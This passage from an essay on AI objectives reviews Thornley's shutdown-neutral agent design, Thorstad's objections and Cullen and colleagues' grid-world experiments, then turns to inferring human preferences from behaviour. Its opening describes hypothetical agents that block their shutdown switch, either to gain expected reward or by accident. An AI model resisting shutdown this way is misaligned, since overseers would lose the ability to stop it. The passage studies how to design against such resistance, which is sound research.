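An agent that maximises expected berries blocks the switch, because that yields 3.7 berries on average instead of 2.3. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length, and it leaves the switch alone because that is better in both columns. To derive this behaviour from preferences over histories, Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely.

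The guarantee applies when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. Thornley argues that this is almost always the case because resisting uses up time or resources. One exception is a robot that builds its berry store on top of the shutdown switch, simply because that is the most convenient place for it. The robot would block the switch by accident, so the designer would need several switches.

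Thorstad's main objection is that a longer history is often worth having. He discusses 2026 work in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. The training method builds on Thornley's proposal and encourages agents to vary how long their histories last. The agents chose the available lengths almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

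But Cullen and colleagues' measure of success ignores the coins an agent misses by stopping early. If a short history offers one coin and a long one offers two, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long one offers 100, the agent averages 50.5 instead of 100, yet it still scores as perfectly useful. Thorstad thinks this loss is worth accepting only if shutdown resistance is a serious danger, and argues that the existing evidence for that danger is weak.

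Thornley expects agents in the real world to think that every length is possible whatever they do. They would then have no reason to choose a length at random, and would only refuse to give anything up for more time. This reduces the drawback but doesn't remove it. In the forager example, suppose running out of energy counts as shutdown, and a robot at energy 1 can either eat or pick a berry for its keeper. Picking the berry gives a higher total for every possible length, so the robot picks it and probably runs out of energy. To prevent this, the designer would have to count only the keeper's switch as shutdown. A robot with no energy would then be in a long history with few berries, which it would prefer to avoid.

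### Learning from people whose choices depend on their condition

A designer can try to learn an objective from people's behaviour instead of choosing one. This is harder if the record leaves out their internal states. Suppose a woman eats on ten of twenty occasions because she is hungry on only those ten. A program given only data on whether she ate may model her as indifferent to food, and an assistant based on it would offer her meals at random.

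Recording her hunger solves this problem, but if she chooses in advance, her choices can't separate her beliefs from her values, just as Mr Smith's bets couldn't. Suppose she packs a meal instead of a book for a journey. She may think there is a 3/4 chance that she will be hungry and mind hunger as much as boredom, or she may think the chance is 1/2 and mind hunger three times as much as boredom.

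An assistant that knows more than she does needs to know which explanation is right, so that it can tell whether to correct her beliefs or respect her values. If the true chance of hunger is 2/5, the book has the higher expected utility on the first explanation (0.6 to 0.4), but the meal does on the second (1.2 to 0.6).

Savage's theory seems to separate people's beliefs from their utilities by assuming that they rank outcomes the same way in every state. The economist Edi Karni has argued that this is not enough. A woman who prefers $20 to $10 whether she is well or ill ranks them the same way in both states, but the extra $10 may matter much less to her when she is ill. Savage's method yields a single set of probabilities because it also assumes that the utility scale is the same in every state, which her choices can't confirm. Those probabilities might therefore not match her beliefs.

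More varied evidence can help. In a version of Drèze's method, the assistant could tell the traveller that the chance of hunger is 2/5 and see what she packs. If she believes the forecast and still takes the meal, the first explanation is wrong.

Beliefs also affect how people judge short recordings of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person who compares two unfinished histories by adding each one's rewards so far to a value for the state where it stops. That value can depend on what the person expects to happen next.

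A viewer compares two clips of the forager starting at energy 3. In the first it rests and drops to 2, and in the second it eats and rises to 5, which is farther from its set point. If the viewer expects two more steps with food available, the lowest total distance from the set point is 2 after resting and 3 after eating, so the viewer prefers the first clip. If the viewer wrongly believes that the bush is about to be bare, the totals are 6 and 3, so the viewer prefers the second. A program that ignored these expectations would infer from this second preference that the viewer likes energy 5 better than energy 2.

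People's attitudes to risk can depend on their past as well. Suppose someone needs four berries by evening and has one choice left. A safe bush gives one berry, and a risky one gives three or none with equal probability. If they already have three berries, the safe bush guarantees success, but if they have only one, they can reach four only by choosing the risky bush. Most methods of learning from behaviour assume that people maximise the expected total, which would mean choosing the risky bush in both cases.

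*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, ICML 2025) replaces that assumption with a model in which choices can depend on the entire past. A utility function represents the person's attitude to risk, and two provably efficient algorithms estimate it from demonstrations. In small experiments, the model described behaviour better than existing methods.

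Lazzati and Metelli also show that behaviour in one environment usually fits several utility functions. The two berry choices fit someone who gets nothing from having fewer than four berries, but also someone who gets half as much satisfaction from three as from four. Watching the same person in other environments narrows the possibilities. For example, seeing whether they keep three berries or gamble them for a chance of four would help show how much they value three.
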